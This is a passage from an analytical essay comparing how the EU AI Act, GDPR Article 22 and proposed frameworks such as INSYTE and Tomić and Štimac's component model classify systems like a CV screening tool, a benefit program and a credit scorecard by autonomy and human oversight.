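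A regulator can examine a design once, before anyone buys the product. To enforce a rule about use, it has to visit the product's users repeatedly, because their habits change. But a regulator that examines only designs will not find out when a recruiter stops reading the CVs.

The definitions also differ on whose involvement counts. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a system's freedom from the engineer who builds it and its freedom from the operator who runs it. The benefit program has no freedom from its engineers, who settled everything it would do, but a great deal from its operator, because it was then left to run on its own. The CV tool is the opposite, because its ranking criteria came from data rather than from its developers, and a recruiter looks at every list.

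This is why the AI Act covers one of the two systems and Article 22 covers the other. The AI Act's inference test depends largely on the designer, since it excludes programs whose rules are "defined solely by natural persons". Article 22 depends on whoever reviews the individual decision. The designer's contribution is irrelevant, so it doesn't help a claimant to know that a person chose the income limit two years ago.

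The European Commission counts manual controls as direct involvement, and automated controls through which people delegate or supervise as indirect involvement. The travel budget would be indirect, because the manager who set it is, in a sense, involved in every booking the agent makes. None of the texts specifies how much weight such a limit should carry compared with a person who looks at each purchase.

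### One tool and two small changes

Suppose the employer sets the CV tool to send rejections automatically to everyone outside the top 50. The model and its scores stay the same. According to the European Commission, a hiring recommendation becomes a decision when it is applied automatically. The AI Act covers both recommendations and decisions, so its entry stays at yes, though the employer would need to think harder about oversight. The Article 22 entry changes from disputed to yes. If the recruiter instead read every application and often departed from the ranking, the Article 22 entry would probably change to no.

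The employer could keep the automatic rejections but replace the trained model with a spreadsheet formula that gives five points for a degree and one for each year of experience. The AI Act entry would then change from yes to no, and the high-risk duties would no longer apply. Article 22 would still apply, and the tool's row would be the same as the benefit program's.

The first change altered what people did and affected only the automated-decision entry. The second altered the software and affected the entries for the OECD, the AI Act and both American definitions, but not the automated-decision entry. An employer can therefore escape one law without affecting its position under the other. Neither change necessarily makes the applicants better off. The formula is easier to explain to them, but it may be a worse guide to who can do the job, and it can also be unfair, for instance to people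 who took time off to care for a relative.

### Regulating the parts of a system

Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, argue that the AI Act's definition establishes which systems regulators oversee but does not tell them what to examine in those systems. In their breakdown of the definition, they restate "varying levels of autonomy" as an "unspecified level of automation and autonomy", which suggests that they think the phrase gives regulators little to use.

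The title comes from their analogy. An octopus can change its colour and the shape of its limbs, so a definition based on those features soon fails. It always has three hearts and eight limbs. Tomić and Štimac think that AI systems likewise have three parts that will outlast any particular technology, and they list three issues for regulators under each:

- The *decision model* is the forecasting model together with the rule that acts on its forecasts. The issues are whether the model suits its context, whether the decision rules are ethical and leave room for human oversight, and whether the training data are biased.
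- The *data* raise issues of privacy in training, privacy and security in use, and transfer between companies or countries.
- The *interface* raises issues of honest design, accessibility, and the protection of vulnerable people such as children.

Tomić and Štimac's idea of a decision model is useful for the scorecard. A radiology tool might estimate the probability that a patient has a disease, then flag the scan if that probability is above a threshold. The decision model includes both the probability and the threshold. Tomić and Štimac say there is still a decision rule when a doctor reads the probabilities, because the system influences the doctor's decision. They also give logistic regression as an example of a forecasting model.

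If the EU adopted this approach, the rules would cover the scorecard, whose status is now disputed, whether analysts or software had set the bands. They would still cover the CV tool. Human oversight would become one of the nine issues to examine, so nobody could use the recruiter's signature to argue that the rules did not apply.

The benefit program would still be hard to classify. It has a decision rule but makes no forecast, and Tomić and Štimac assume that AI systems rely on data-driven processes. On a strict reading, the program falls outside the definition, and the claimant still has to rely on Article 22.

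This points to a weakness in the analogy. Having three hearts helps to distinguish an octopus from a dog, but having data and an interface does not help to distinguish an AI system from a payroll program, which has both. Tomić and Štimac say every AI system is a decision model, but a regulator deciding what the law covers needs to know whether every decision model is an AI system. Their proposal therefore still needs something like the existing definition to determine which systems are covered. They seem to accept this, since they present their framework as an addition to the AI Act that would keep its risk tiers.

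The duties would change most. Tomić and Štimac want regulators to evaluate all AI systems by their components, with extra scrutiny in sensitive settings, because they worry that a focus on high-risk uses lets problems in ordinary consumer products go unnoticed. The speech recogniser would get attention it doesn't get now. An inspector might check whether it works for people with a speech impairment, how securely it stores recordings, and whether users can transfer their voice profiles to another company.

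That could be valuable, but it would be a lot of work. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements, so even a light look at nine issues would be an added requirement for most of them. Regulators would need statisticians to judge whether a model suits its context and accessibility specialists to judge the interface. They would also have to divide the work with data protection authorities, which already deal with several of the nine issues.

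Tomić and Štimac reply that a clearer structure would reduce the burden, because companies could predict what regulators wanted and regulators would stop pursuing scattered agendas. This is plausible for the cost of legal uncertainty, since a lender would spend less on lawyers if it knew that its scorecard was covered. It is less convincing for the cost of inspections. Tomić and Štimac estimate neither cost, and nobody could yet do so, because they leave the choice of regulatory tools to policymakers.

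The list of components is also based on limited evidence. Tomić and Štimac drew on five interviews, more than 20 position papers and reports, and their own experience of the field, and they acknowledge that others might add a component such as infrastructure. Another possible addition would cover the tools the agent can use and how well its developer has isolated it from other systems. Much of the agent's risk comes from these two factors, and neither fits neatly under decision model, data or interface.

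### Eight axes instead of one level

Porter and colleagues developed INSYTE, mostly at the University of York, as a way to describe systems, and they do not offer it as a legal definition. They object to scales that reduce a system to a single level of autonomy. They note that on one widely used scale a level 3 car relies on a person as a fallback, while a level 3 ship on a maritime scale does not. A low level can also hide other risks, such as those from a rapidly changing environment.

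INSYTE grades a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight axes:

- underspecification, meaning how little of its behaviour people wrote out in advance
- adaptiveness to uncertainty and change
- the breadth of its tasks
- the depth, or complexity, of its tasks
- the diversity of its environment
- how fast and how much that environment changes
- independence from human intervention
- independence from human oversight

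The result is a shape on a radar chart. Eight axes with six possible grades each allow 6<sup>8</sup>, or about 1.7 million, shapes.

Separating intervention from oversight is the most useful step for the law. Intervention means a person has to act for the system to work properly, while oversight means somebody monitors or checks it. The buying agent might need no help, which is level 5 on intervention, while an employee watches every booking as it happens, which is level 0 on oversight. If the employee only checks the bill after each trip, the agent is at level 3 on oversight. The AI Act's preamble doesn't distinguish the two and refers only to "some degree of independence".

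The intervention axis also helps with the disputed entry for the CV tool, because it assigns level 1 to a system that only informs a human decision and level 2 to one that directs it. This distinction is close to the question the SCHUFA ruling left open about how heavily a lender must rely on a score. INSYTE doesn't set that threshold, but an employer using it would have to state whether it thinks the tool informs or directs its decisions.

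INSYTE would replace each yes or no in the table with a profile of scores. The benefit program would get 0 for underspecification, because people wrote its entire rule, and 5 for intervention. It would also get 5 for oversight if the office reviewed cases only after something had gone wrong. Whether people set the scorecard's bands by hand or software finds them may decide whether the AI Act applies, but under INSYTE it would change the profile by only a level or two on one axis. That seems a fairer description, since both versions of the scorecard may refuse the same people.

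A legislature still has to decide who is covered. If it set the threshold at level 2 for underspecification, lenders would have the same reason as before to aim just below it.

None of the eight axes measures how badly a mistake would hurt somebody. The benefit program would score at or near zero on six of them, yet it can leave a family without rent money. Porter and colleagues suggest that regulators and insurers could calculate an overall risk score from the profiles. If that score were the sum of the axes, the benefit program would rank among the safer systems. The profile makes more sense as a supplement to a list of sensitive uses. Porter and colleagues mostly present it that way, pointing out that some systems in a high-risk category are more predictable than others.

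INSYTE may be better suited to Article 14 of the AI Act, because it could avoid the circularity in matching oversight to autonomy. Adding a reviewer changes only the last two of INSYTE's eight axes, so a regulator could use the other six to judge how much oversight a system needs and the last two to check how much it gets. The regulator could also use the depth axis to identify where human approval may be an ineffective check, because Porter and colleagues think even expert users are unlikely to be able to verify very complex tasks in real time.

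Using INSYTE would mostly require judgement from regulators. Sixteen people tried it on systems they chose, seven in a first round and nine in a second, after Porter and colleagues had revised it. Four of the seven in the first round and all nine in the second found the process manageable, meaning that it took "some effort" at most. Fifteen of the 16 thought it could be useful in their work, but some participants struggled to choose between neighbouring levels. One asked whether the user of a medical decision-support tool counts as part of the system. The same question arises for the recruiter who approves the CV list. Porter and colleagues recommend that teams with several kinds of expertise grade the systems, which a large hospital can arrange more easily than a small software company or a local inspector.

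The trial covered ease of use and perceived usefulness, and none of its 16 evaluators was a lawyer. It did not test whether two teams would independently give the same system the same grades, which a regulator would need to know before attaching duties to those grades. When Cihon and colleagues tested their own method for grading agents, the scorers agreed fairly well overall but poorly on which actions an agent could take. Companies would also have a reason to give their own systems low grades. Porter and colleagues advise choosing the higher level when in doubt, and their worksheet has a space for justifying each choice, so an inspector could at least challenge the justifications.
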